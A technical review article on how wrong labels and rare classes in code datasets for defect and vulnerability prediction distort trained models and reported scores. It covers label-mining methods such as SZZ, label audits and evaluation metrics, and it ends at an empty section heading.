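# Label noise and class imbalance in code datasets: effects on trained models and reported results

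## Labelled code data, wrong labels and rare classes

Label noise means that some examples in a dataset have wrong labels, the answers a model learns from. Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. Both are common in the datasets researchers use to train and test models for source code, such as models that predict which files contain bugs or which functions an attacker could exploit. Researchers test such a model by comparing its predictions with the labels of examples it has not seen.

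Labelling code accurately takes a lot of expert time. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* that four professional security researchers spent 600 working hours labelling Devign, a dataset of C functions. Most dataset builders therefore assign labels by rule, for instance by marking as vulnerable every function that a security fix changed. These mined labels take little effort to produce in large numbers, but many of them are wrong.

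### What the models predict

In defect prediction, an example is a file, a class or a commit (a recorded code change), and the model estimates whether it contains a bug. Some models take measurements as input, such as the number of lines, branches and earlier changes, while others take the code itself. A 400-line source file from one release, for example, might be labelled "defective" because developers fixed a bug in it after that release.

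Vulnerability detection looks only for flaws with security consequences, and each example in the data is usually a single function. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows one from the image library LibTIFF, labelled "vulnerable". The function reads two integers from an image file and returns their quotient without checking for a zero divisor, so a crafted image could crash the program. Most work treats the task as a yes-or-no question. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found that 156 of 227 studies do this and 90 ask for the type of flaw (some do both).

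A third line of work trains models to sort the warnings of static analysers, which search code for faults without running it and raise many false alarms. Each example is a warning together with the code it points to. In the D2A dataset, a warning is positive if it disappears after a bug-fixing commit and negative if it remains (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*).

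Models that classify issue reports work on prose instead of code. A report that the program crashes when the user rotates the screen would be labelled "bug", and a request for a dark theme would be labelled "feature request". Some models detect only the few reports that describe a security problem.

In each task, the positive class is the class of interest (defective, vulnerable, worth acting on) and the negative class is everything else. A positive label alone carries little information. Nong and colleagues note that the label "vulnerable" on a function establishes only that someone called the function vulnerable. It does not show which statement is at fault, whether an attacker can reach that statement, or whether the label is correct.

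### Wrong positive labels and missed positive labels

A wrong positive label is a positive label on a negative example, such as a function that a developer only reformatted in the same commit as a security fix. A missed positive label is a negative label on a positive example, such as a function whose vulnerability nobody has reported yet. Both are errors in the data and are easy to confuse with a model's false positives and false negatives, which are errors in its predictions.

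In vulnerability datasets, wrong positive labels are easier to find than wrong negative ones, because each positive label comes with a fix or a warning that a reviewer can read. Croft and colleagues sampled positive labels from three real-world datasets and judged 20 to 71% of them to be wrong. They did not check negative labels, because no source can establish that a piece of code contains no vulnerability.

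The damage from wrong labels depends on which examples are mislabelled as well as how many. Theorists distinguish three forms of label noise.

- **Random noise** gives every label the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the example and whatever its true class. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, requires η to stay below one half. Slips by a crowd worker are of this kind, according to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025).
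- **Class-dependent noise** has two rates: η₋, the share of truly negative examples that carry a positive label, and η₊, the share of truly positive examples that carry a negative one. Either may exceed one half, but their sum normally has to stay below 1. At a sum of exactly 1, truly positive and truly negative examples receive the positive label equally often, and the label no longer says anything about the truth.
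- **Example-dependent noise** lets the probability of an error vary from one example to the next, even within a class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the usual reason: hard or ambiguous examples attract more wrong labels than easy ones.

Errors in mined code labels are best described as example-dependent. Croft and colleagues found that correct labels typically came from small, focused fixing commits, whereas large commits with mixed contents produced errors. Errors also depend on the project. In the Big-Vul dataset, 36% of the vulnerable entries come from the Chromium browser, and most of the links between Chromium's vulnerability reports and fixing commits were faulty. A model can learn such patterns as if they were properties of vulnerable code.

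Label noise from different sources can also affect training differently, even at similar rates. Islam and colleagues generated example-dependent noise by degrading the inputs, for example by blurring images, and having a pool of classifiers label them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed in ways they had not under comparable amounts of noise from unreliable raters. The experiments used images and census-style tables, so they suggest a possible risk for work on code but aren't direct evidence about it.

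Many papers call the three forms of label noise NCAR (noisy completely at random), NAR (noisy at random) and NNAR (noisy not at random), but the meanings of NAR and NNAR vary. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), which credits the scheme to a 2014 survey by Frénay and Verleysen, uses NAR for class-dependent noise and NNAR for example-dependent noise. Diochnos uses NAR for both and reserves NNAR for noise added deliberately by an adversary. The terms "class-dependent" and "example-dependent" avoid this ambiguity.

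### Class shares and base rates

How rare the positive class looks depends heavily on the dataset. Croft and colleagues examined four collections of C and C++ functions:

| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Functions | Vulnerable | Negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Public vulnerability records linked to fixes | 188,636 | 5.78% | 16.3 |
| Devign | Developers' commits, filtered by hand | 27,318 | 45.61% | 1.2 |
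| D2A | Static-analyser warnings before and after fixes | 1,295,623 | 1.44% | 68.4 |
| Juliet | Artificial programs with known flaws | 253,002 | 36.77% | 1.7 |

These shares largely reflect how each dataset's builders gathered negatives. Big-Vul's negatives are all the unchanged functions in files that a security fix modified, so each fix yields many of them. Devign's negatives come from commits unrelated to security, and its split is nearly even. Each Juliet program contains a flawed version and a sound one.

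The share of vulnerable code varies widely between datasets, and it can also differ between versions of a dataset with the same name. Across the 17 datasets for which Kaniewski and colleagues state a share, the vulnerable share ranges from 0.7% to 100%. They count 264,919 functions in Big-Vul, 4.5% of them vulnerable, and 48,687 in Devign, 48.0% of them vulnerable. Their table also lists a smaller version of Devign, which matches the one in the CodeXGLUE benchmark collection. Guo and colleagues list 12,460 vulnerable functions and 14,858 secure ones for that version.

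The base rate is the share of examples that are truly positive in the code where people will use the model, rather than in the dataset. Guo and colleagues give the example of one vulnerability in every 500 C functions, or 0.2%, for code written by experienced developers. At that rate, vulnerable functions are more than 200 times as common in Devign as in the code a detector would search.

Label noise also has a larger effect on rare classes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and random noise flips 10% of the labels in each class. Then 97 non-vulnerable functions are labelled vulnerable, and 3 vulnerable ones are labelled non-vulnerable. Although 90% of all labels are still correct, only 27 of the 124 functions labelled vulnerable, or 22%, actually are.

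### Reading a score

Keep the 1,000 functions, now with correct labels, and suppose that a model flags 45 of them. The confusion matrix sorts its predictions by whether they were right:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 18 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) | 30 |
| Not vulnerable | 27 false positives (FP) | 943 true negatives (TN) | 970 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

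The common metrics combine these four cells in different ways. The last column gives the result for a classifier that always predicts "not vulnerable".

| Metric | Formula | This model | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40.0% | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60.0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.8% | 0% |
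| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.48 | 0 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.47 | 0 by convention |

A classifier that flags nothing has higher accuracy than the model that finds 18 of the 30 vulnerable functions. It is right about all 970 sound functions and wrong about all 30 vulnerable ones, so its accuracy is 97%. The model misses 12 vulnerable functions and raises 27 false alarms, so its accuracy is 96.1%. A 3% share of vulnerable functions is realistic for a research dataset. PrimeVul, the dataset from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so flagging nothing would also give 97% accuracy there. It would give 98.6% on D2A, but only 54.4% on Devign.

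Guo and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on functions from the telephony software Asterisk. The model reached 99.77% accuracy but only 44.44% recall, so it missed more than half of the vulnerable functions. The dataset contained 56 vulnerable functions and 17,070 secure ones, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have reached about 99.67% accuracy.

Precision is the share of flagged code that is actually vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low, and it does not depend on true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association between prediction and label. When negatives are plentiful, the false-positive rate can be low even if most of the flagged code is not vulnerable. In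 the worked example, the rate is under 3%, yet false positives outnumber true positives by three to two.

All of these figures are for a single threshold. A model usually outputs a score for each function and flags those that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a lower threshold catches 24 of the 30 vulnerable functions but also raises 97 false alarms. Recall rises to 80%, the false-positive rate rises to 10%, and precision falls to about 20%. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

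The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Random scores give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positives, 0.03 in this example, so the same PR-AUC can be good on one dataset and poor on another. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reported PR-AUC and F1 for detectors on PrimeVul, where the best models reached an F1 of only about 20%. The metrics also respond differently when the base rate changes, which matters whenever the class ratio in a test set differs from that in the code a detector is used on.

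### Errors in training data and errors in test data

Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. Wrong labels in the training set change what the model learns. It may learn to flag reformatted code, or to ignore a kind of flaw that nobody reported. Errors in the test set change only the model's score.

Diochnos keeps the two apart by name. A model's risk is its error rate against the truth. Its error rate against labels that may be faulty is only a disagreement rate. For random noise the link between them is simple. A model with risk R disagrees with a test label either when the model is wrong and the label right, or when the model is right and the label wrong. That gives

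R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

With 10% noise, the model above would show an error rate of 13.1% instead of 3.9%, and the classifier that flags nothing would show 12.4% instead of 3.0%. On average, their order stays the same. Class-dependent noise may not preserve the order, because it changes the weights of false alarms and missed vulnerabilities in the measured error by different amounts, so a worse model can show a lower error rate.

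Croft and colleagues tested separately how contradictory labels affect evaluation and training. They looked for identical code that appears in a dataset with both labels, and removed the negative copies either from the test set alone or from both the training and test sets. The detector was LineVul, which builds on CodeBERT. On Juliet, cleaning only the test set raised the MCC from 0.910 to 0.987, so most of the apparent shortfall had come from contradictory labels in the test set. On D2A, the MCC stayed at 0 when they cleaned only the test set and reached 0.748 when they also cleaned the training data, because the contradictions there had kept the model from learning at all.

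Nearly all of D2A consists of near-copies, many of them shared between the training and test sets, so the 0.748 is not evidence of a good detector. In a separate comparison, removing the shared copies cut the MCC from 0.774 to 0.141.

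## How labels are mined from project histories and where errors enter

Mined labels usually come from bug fixes. Someone reports a problem and gives the report a type such as "bug", then a developer commits a fix and may mention the report's number in the commit message. A script later selects the reports that describe bugs, finds the commits that fixed them and labels the code that those commits changed. Some scripts also look for the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Code that the script doesn't reach gets the negative label by default.

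Developers keep project histories to coordinate their work, not to provide labels. Each step in mining labels from these histories adds its own kind of error.

### Issue reports with the wrong type

Projects collect issue reports in a tracker such as Jira or Bugzilla, where each report has a type. To gather bugs, a dataset builder selects the closed reports of type "bug". In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) tested how reliable these types are. They read 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects, including the comments and, if the type was still unclear, the code change. They classified the reports by fixed rules, counting a null-pointer exception as a bug, for example, but heavy memory use caused by a poor algorithm as a request for improvement. One author classified every report, and a second rechecked the 3,093 reports whose type the first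 considered wrong, without seeing the first author's answer. The inspections took 725 hours.

Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else: 9.0% were improvement requests, 5.1% documentation problems, 3.9% feature requests, 2.8% refactorings and 13.0% a mixed group of other tasks. The share ranged from 24.9% in Jackrabbit to 40.8% in Rhino. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody rechecked the reports whose type the first author had accepted.

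Trusting the type field produces many wrong positive labels but few missed bugs, since only 2.8% of the feature requests and 2.3% of the improvement requests were really bugs. The tracker also affects how often the type is wrong. Bugzilla offers fewer types than Jira by default, which leaves "feature request" as the only alternative to "bug". In the two Bugzilla projects, 57% and 60% of the feature requests had the wrong type, compared with at most 9% in the three Jira projects.

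Many of these reports are misclassified only from a data miner's point of view, because a developer has to resolve a complaint whether or not it describes a bug. One Jackrabbit report, filed as a bug, described heavy memory use with Oracle databases. The developers responded with a new algorithm that needed less memory. Under the classification rules, this was an improvement, since the program had no defect.

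When a feature request is misfiled as a bug, the files changed to implement it are wrongly labelled defective. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. Among the 10% of files with the most recorded bugs, between 16% and 40% no longer belonged in that group once the issue types were corrected. A model trained on the original labels would partly learn where developers add features. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, later checked issue types in 38 Apache projects and found that about 43% of the reports filed as bugs were mislabelled (0.74 for every correct one).

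### Fixes without a link to a report

Next, the script must find the commit that fixed each bug. It searches commit messages for report numbers, which developers only sometimes include. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) could link 55% of fixed bugs to a commit in NetBeans, 50% in the Apache web server, 31% in Eclipse and 8% in OpenOffice. Their script accounted for few of the missing links. When they manually checked 1,500 commit messages without a link, they found only six links that it had overlooked.

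Missing links do more harm when they are not random, because the linked bugs are then a biased sample. Bird and colleagues found that severe bugs were linked less often than minor ones in several datasets, although they had expected developers to take more care over serious bugs and link them more often. In the Apache web server, 63% of the fixed minor bugs had a link but only 15% of the "blockers", the most severe class. The linked share also fell with rising severity in Gnome and in their own Eclipse data, though not in AspectJ or in an older Eclipse dataset. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) calls this pattern linkage bias.

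The fixer's experience also made a difference to whether a bug was linked in four of the six projects. In Eclipse, the median fixer of a linked bug had already closed 457 bugs, compared with 188 across all fixed bugs. Code repaired without a link stays in the negative class, so the missed positive labels fall disproportionately on severe bugs and on bugs fixed by less experienced people.

Matching numbers also creates false links between commits and issues. The usual procedure is the first half of the SZZ algorithm, whose second half traces bugs to their origin. It searches for an issue matching any number in a commit message, then runs a few plausibility checks, such as whether the commit's author was assigned to the issue. In the study of Apache projects, Herbold and colleagues compared its output with 18,721 links that they accepted as correct. They had checked 5,311 of these by hand.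 The other 13,410 came from commit messages that began with a link to a single issue, and a sample of 1,000 of these contained no errors. In the median project, SZZ found 85.4% of the correct links and added wrong links equal to 12.3% of the correct total.

Practices specific to individual projects caused the worst results. In Commons Collections, many issues had no assigned developer, so the plausibility check failed and the procedure found only 18.8% of the links. In Parquet, commit messages cited GitHub pull requests by number. The procedure looked up these numbers in Jira, where they belonged to unrelated issues, and produced more than four wrong links for every correct one.

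Wrong links and wrong issue types together cause many labeling errors. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes actually fixed a bug, and SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

### Keyword search in commit messages

A simpler method is to skip the issue tracker and search commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "overflow". Fixing commits for PROMISE, a widely used collection of defect data for Java classes, were identified with text patterns like these. Security researchers use longer word lists to find vulnerability fixes that never reached a public database.

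Many of these words have more than one meaning. Le and Babar (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, give the example of "hash", which is both a cryptographic technique and an ordinary data structure. A search for it returns routine work on hash tables along with security fixes. "Issue" and "error" cause similar problems. Wrong positive labels therefore tend to occur in code that shares its ordinary vocabulary with security.

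Keyword search also misses fixes that developers describe in neutral terms or don't announce. Le and Babar cite earlier research in which more than 60% of vulnerability-fixing commits were not reported as such. Some of these omissions are deliberate. In one OpenSSL commit, the developer wrote that an attack on the old code had been demonstrated but worked only from the same machine, so the flaw received no public identifier. The number of fixes a search finds therefore depends on how openly each project's developers write about security.

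### Labelling everything that a fix changed

Once a script has found a fixing commit, it must identify the faulty code. Most builders of vulnerability datasets take the version of the program just before the fix and label every function that the fix changed as vulnerable. This rule made large datasets such as Big-Vul possible, because it replaces expert judgement with a comparison of two versions. However, not every function changed by a fix is vulnerable. This weakness was known early, and Nong and colleagues point out that the description of the CVEfixes dataset already included a warning about it.

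Commit 3e5cdf1 to zstd, a compression library from Facebook, is the listed fix for CVE-2019-11922, a flaw that could let an attacker write data beyond the end of an output buffer. The commit changes four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable, but only one of the changes affects what the program does. The other three add logging calls.

Zhang and Chen (2026) confirmed this in *VulValidate* by running the code. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, build the library as it was before and after the fix and look for an input that triggered the flaw. The flaw was in `ZSTD_buildCTable`, which writes a table into the output buffer. In one branch, the function stored a byte without checking that any space was left. The only check came earlier, before the header of that part of the output, and other tables could use up the remaining space before the function stored the byte.

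The agent constructed an input that exactly filled a 192-byte buffer before the function reached this branch. The old version then wrote one byte past the end, while the fixed version returned a buffer-too-small error. Adding the missing check to `ZSTD_buildCTable` was enough to stop the out-of-bounds write.

The other three functions showed no fault of their own when run in either version. One appeared in the error trace only because it calls `ZSTD_buildCTable`, and the other two did not appear in it. Three of the four labels are therefore false positives. Because Big-Vul stores each function as it was before the fix, these three examples don't contain the added logging calls that led to their labels. A model has to find some other feature that distinguishes them from sound code.

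The recorded flaw type was also wrong. The public record classifies the vulnerability as a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of parallel operations, but the test showed a missing size check. A model trained to name flaw types would learn the wrong type even from the one function that is vulnerable.

One commit can produce several wrong labels, and these errors fall on particular kinds of code: callers of the faulty function, helper functions, tests and unrelated code that the developer changed in the same commit. The rule can also miss vulnerable code. If a developer repairs a flaw by adding a check to the calling function, the caller is labeled vulnerable but the function that contains the flaw is not.

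Labels for whole files can contain fewer errors. Le and Babar collected 1,604 files changed by publicly reported security fixes in OpenSSL and FFmpeg. In 1,409 cases the fix had changed only that file, so they assumed the label was correct. They checked the other 195 by hand and rejected 22, about 1% of the total. Some of the rejected files had only received a new function or error message that the repair needed. However, both projects tend to make small security fixes, and a correct label on a file doesn't identify the vulnerable function inside it.

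### Tangled commits

The zstd developers added their logging calls in the same commit as a repair. Researchers use the term "tangled" for commits that mix a repair with other changes. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a typical fix is repair. They recruited dozens of researchers to label 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labeled each line independently, and a label counted if at least three agreed.

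| Purpose of the changed line | All changed lines | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring or unrelated improvement | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| No agreement among the four | 15.0% | 17.4% |

Only a quarter of the changed lines repaired the bug, but much of the rest is easy to filter out because a script can recognise test files, comments and blank lines. Refactorings and unrelated improvements are harder to detect, but they made up only 4.3% of the changed lines in production code. The amount of noise therefore depends on how carefully a dataset builder filters. Herbold and colleagues estimate that without manual untangling, between 3% and 47% of the data is noisy, depending on what researchers use it for.

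Large commits contain a disproportionate share of the changed lines that are not part of the repair. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines belonged to the repair, compared with 49.2% across all commits combined. Similarly, Croft and colleagues found that correct vulnerability labels tended to come from small, focused fixes.

Disagreement over which lines belong to a fix limits what any cleaning can achieve, because even people who read the whole commit sometimes differ. For 14.3% of the changed lines in production code, at least one person considered the line part of the repair but the group could not agree. The study estimated that 7.9% of individual judgements were careless mistakes, which is too few to explain the number of such lines.

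### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

A fix shows when a bug ended. To label commits as risky, or to decide which releases contained the bug, a dataset builder also needs to know when it began. The standard tool is the second half of SZZ, an algorithm from 2005 named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It works as follows:

1. Take the lines that a fixing commit deleted or modified.
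2. Find the earlier commit that last changed each of these lines, using the version-control command `git blame`.
3. Accept that commit if it is older than the bug report. Reject a later one, unless it was itself an incomplete fix or also introduced a different bug.
4. Label the accepted commits as bug-introducing and all others as clean.

Suppose a developer writes a loop in March that reads one element too many. In June a colleague reindents the file, in August a user reports a crash, and in September someone corrects the loop. Basic SZZ traces the bug to the June commit, because that commit was the last to change the line before the fix. This single tracing error produces both a false positive (the harmless June commit) and a false negative (the faulty March commit).

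Several variants of SZZ address this problem. AG-SZZ ignores cosmetic changes such as reindentation, RA-SZZ excludes refactorings, and R-SZZ keeps only the most recent candidate. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) also describes A-SZZ, which accounts for lines that a fix adds, and V-SZZ, which is designed for vulnerabilities.

Basic SZZ cannot trace a bug when the fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, because added lines have no history. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) measured such failures on the Linux kernel, whose developers have routinely named the bug-introducing commit in their fixes since 2013. Among 76,046 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits, 17.47% of the fixes were "ghost commits", which SZZ cannot trace. A variant that followed the complete history of every changed line recovered only 17.7%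 of the other failures.

Sometimes the commit that introduced a bug changed entirely different code from the fix. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update one of its callers. The fix corrects the caller, whose history doesn't include the renaming commit. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of the introducing commits had no file in common with the fix. SZZ therefore works worst on bugs of omission and on bugs that involve several parts of a program.

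Recent variants use language models to interpret code changes. In *LLM4SZZ* (2025), a model picks out the faulty statements in a fix and ranks them by how closely they relate to the bug's cause. For other fixes, the model gets more context and chooses among candidate commits. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that starts with `git blame` and searches more widely if this fails. Simple-SZZ-Agent gives the coding agent Claude Code a folder of candidate commits to read.

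Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code only the repository, the fix and a request to find the commit that introduced the bug. They compared the methods on 79 Java fixes from 70 repositories. Each developer had named the introducing commit in the fix's commit message, and the researchers removed this and other hints before the test. They calculated precision and recall by treating the developer's answer as correct.

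| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 |
| RA-SZZ (excludes refactorings) | 0.247 | 0.494 | 0.329 |
| R-SZZ (keeps the latest candidate) | 0.536 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.622 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.685 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Claude Code, free search | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.771 |

More than 70% of the commits that basic SZZ selected were wrong, and it missed about a third of the right ones. In *Problems with SZZ and features*, Herbold and colleagues cite an earlier manual check of 86 bugs in two other projects, with similar precision (24%) and recall (about 70%). Keeping only the latest candidate nearly doubled the precision but lowered the recall. Excluding refactorings did not help on these cases.

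Claude Code rarely traced lines, and `git blame` made up only 1.3% of its Git commands. In about 80% of its runs, it first read through the commit history and then inspected individual commits. A run took 50 seconds and cost about 17 US cents on average, so the method is affordable for datasets with thousands of fixes.

The reference answers contained errors too. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases in which at least one Claude Code run disagreed with the developer's answer. Claude Code was wrong in six and the developer in seven. The other nine had no single correct answer. In four of these, an early commit had introduced a fault that stayed harmless until a later commit changed how the program used the code, so either commit could count as the origin.

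After the researchers corrected or removed the faulty and ambiguous cases, F1 rose to 0.938 for Claude Code and 0.826 for Simple-SZZ-Agent. This comparison is biased towards Claude Code because they looked for errors only where its answers differed from the reference, but it was already ahead on the original labels.

Better tracing does not repair the datasets that researchers already use. The public defect datasets that Herbold and colleagues reviewed date from 2003 to 2020, before any of the variants that use language models. Most of those that label files in a release assign to it every bug that users reported in the following six months, without tracing the bugs. This rule wrongly labels a file as defective if developers introduced the bug after the release, and misses a defective file if the report came after the six months. For every file that the rule correctly labelled as defective,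 it wrongly labelled at least one other as defective and missed about two defective files.

Trackers also have a field for the versions a bug affects, which could replace both methods if people filled it in. In one study that Herbold and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of 32,033 linked bug reports had an entry. Existing entries are often incomplete, because reporters tend to name only the version they are using. One Apache Cayenne reporter was sure that the bug affected all versions, but the field lists just one. Relying on this field leaves many older releases wrongly labelled as clean.

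### Comparing static-analyser warnings before and after a fix

D2A draws its labels from analysis of the code itself. It selects commits whose messages contain words related to fixes or security, runs Infer, a static analyser, on the program before and after each commit, and then removes duplicate and irrelevant warnings. Warnings that disappeared after the commit become the positive examples.

This rule assumes that a warning disappears because the developer repaired a real flaw. A false alarm can also disappear when a developer rewrites or deletes the code that caused it. Le and Babar examined 68 commits each from OpenSSL and FFmpeg that D2A treats as vulnerability fixes but that appear in no public vulnerability record. Only 22 of the OpenSSL commits and 43 of the FFmpeg commits fixed a vulnerability. The others improved existing code, reverted earlier changes, added features or fixed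 errors in the application's logic. One FFmpeg commit, for example, only redefined some variables to make them easier to understand.

These wrong positive labels occur where the analyser, Infer, tends to raise false alarms and where developers often rewrite code. A model trained on D2A can therefore learn the patterns that trigger Infer's false alarms as well as the signs of vulnerable code. Tangling adds to the problem, as the OpenSSL commits in D2A changed 4.19 files on average, compared with 1.44 for publicly reported security fixes.

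Negative examples can also be mislabeled, because a warning that remains after a commit may be either a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Flaws that Infer cannot detect produce no warning in either version, so they never become positive examples. Of the 1,585 fixing commits that D2A lists for the two projects, only 33 were also among the publicly reported fixes.

D2A still finds genuine fixes that other methods miss, including some that developers described in the commit message but never reported to a vulnerability database. Comparing warnings is therefore useful for finding candidates, but a warning's disappearance is weak evidence for a final label.

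### Code that is clean only because nobody has found the defect

All of these procedures label code as defective only when they find some sign of a defect, usually a repair. They label all other code as non-defective, including code with defects that nobody has reported, repaired or linked to a report.

A defect is dormant if people discover it only several releases after it was introduced. *Snoring* (Ahluwalia, Falessi and Di Penta, 2019) introduced the term "snoring" for a class that contains at least one defect but is labeled clean because all its defects are still dormant.

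If a developer introduces a defect in a project's first release and nobody finds and fixes it until the third, the affected class's label depends on when the dataset is built. A researcher who builds it after the second release will label the first release's version of the class as clean, while one who applies the same rule after the third release will label the identical code as defective.

Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, describe a case from Apache BookKeeper. The class in `BookieProtocol.java` is labelled clean in releases 7 and 8 if the labelling is done after release 8. If it is done after release 11, the same versions are labelled defective, because developers had by then fixed an old bug.

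Dormant defects cause only false negatives in the labels. A class labeled defective already has at least one repaired defect on record, and later discoveries don't change that label. Better tracing doesn't reveal dormant defects, since SZZ and the affected-version field both start from bugs that someone has fixed. The errors are concentrated in the newest releases, where users and developers have had the least time to find defects.

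Falessi and colleagues report from their earlier work that most defects in a project stayed dormant for more than 20% of its releases. Even when they ignored half of the releases, more than 25% of the defective classes were still labelled clean. Their 2021 study nevertheless treats the first half of a project's releases as reliable, on the grounds that dormant defects change those labels by no more than 1%. The 25% and 1% figures are compatible if the 1% refers to all classes, most of which are not defective. Models trained on labels that miss dormant defects find fewer of the defective classes.

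Vulnerabilities can also stay hidden for years, so builders of vulnerability datasets can only reduce the amount of vulnerable code among their negative examples. Le and Babar excluded commits whose messages contained security terms and every file with the same name or content as a known vulnerable one. They then inspected 68 of the remaining files in each project and found no vulnerabilities, but still don't describe the files as clean.

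## Checking labels by hand and by running the code

A label audit estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Auditors check a sample of labels against stronger evidence than the mining rule used, such as the full commit, the vulnerability report, the surrounding code or a test run. The result depends heavily on what they count as a correct label. Three teams judged 80%, 47% and 24% of the positive labels in Devign to be correct.

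### Running an audit

Auditors first write down what makes a label correct. For example, if one function passes an unchecked length to a second function, which then writes past the end of a buffer, they must decide whether the label "vulnerable" is correct for the first function, the second or both. They must also decide how to count cases that the raters cannot resolve.

They then draw a random sample. To estimate the share p of correct labels to within a margin e, they need about

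n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

examples, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest sample, so auditors usually do this when they don't know the share. A margin of 10 percentage points at 90% confidence requires 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 67.7, or 68 examples. Croft and colleagues used 70 per dataset. A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence requires 385.

The size of the dataset affects the required sample size only if the sample is a sizeable part of the dataset. For a dataset of N examples, a required sample of n falls to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). The audit plan in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) covers 5,465 pull requests, which lowers the required sample from 385 to 360.

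A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare group. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) estimated how often a model that audits code disputes a static analyser's note. It sampled 40 answers that a text rule had flagged as disputes and 40 that the rule had not flagged, then weighted each group by its actual share of all answers.

At least two raters should judge every example without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

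κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of examples on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), the two raters agreed on 82% of functions. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so κ is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. On a common scale, this is substantial agreement (0.61 to 0.80), just above moderate (0.41 to 0.60).

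Kappa can be very low when one class is rare, even if the raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters each flag 3 of 100 functions, and their choices overlap on one function. They agree on 96 functions, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31. If their choices don't overlap, they still agree on 94 functions, and kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this effect for a model that judged the behaviour of coding agents. The model's kappa with human raters was 0.85 for one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types. Auditors of rare classes should therefore publish the raw counts too. *AgentStripes* (2026) adds a second index that is less sensitive to rare classes.

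Raters calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements, since afterwards they agree by construction. They then settle each dispute by discussion or majority vote and report the share of correct labels with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for samples of this size:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 39 of 100 sampled labels are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels is about 30% to 49%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and a different definition of "correct" can change the result by much more.

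### Three audits of vulnerability labels

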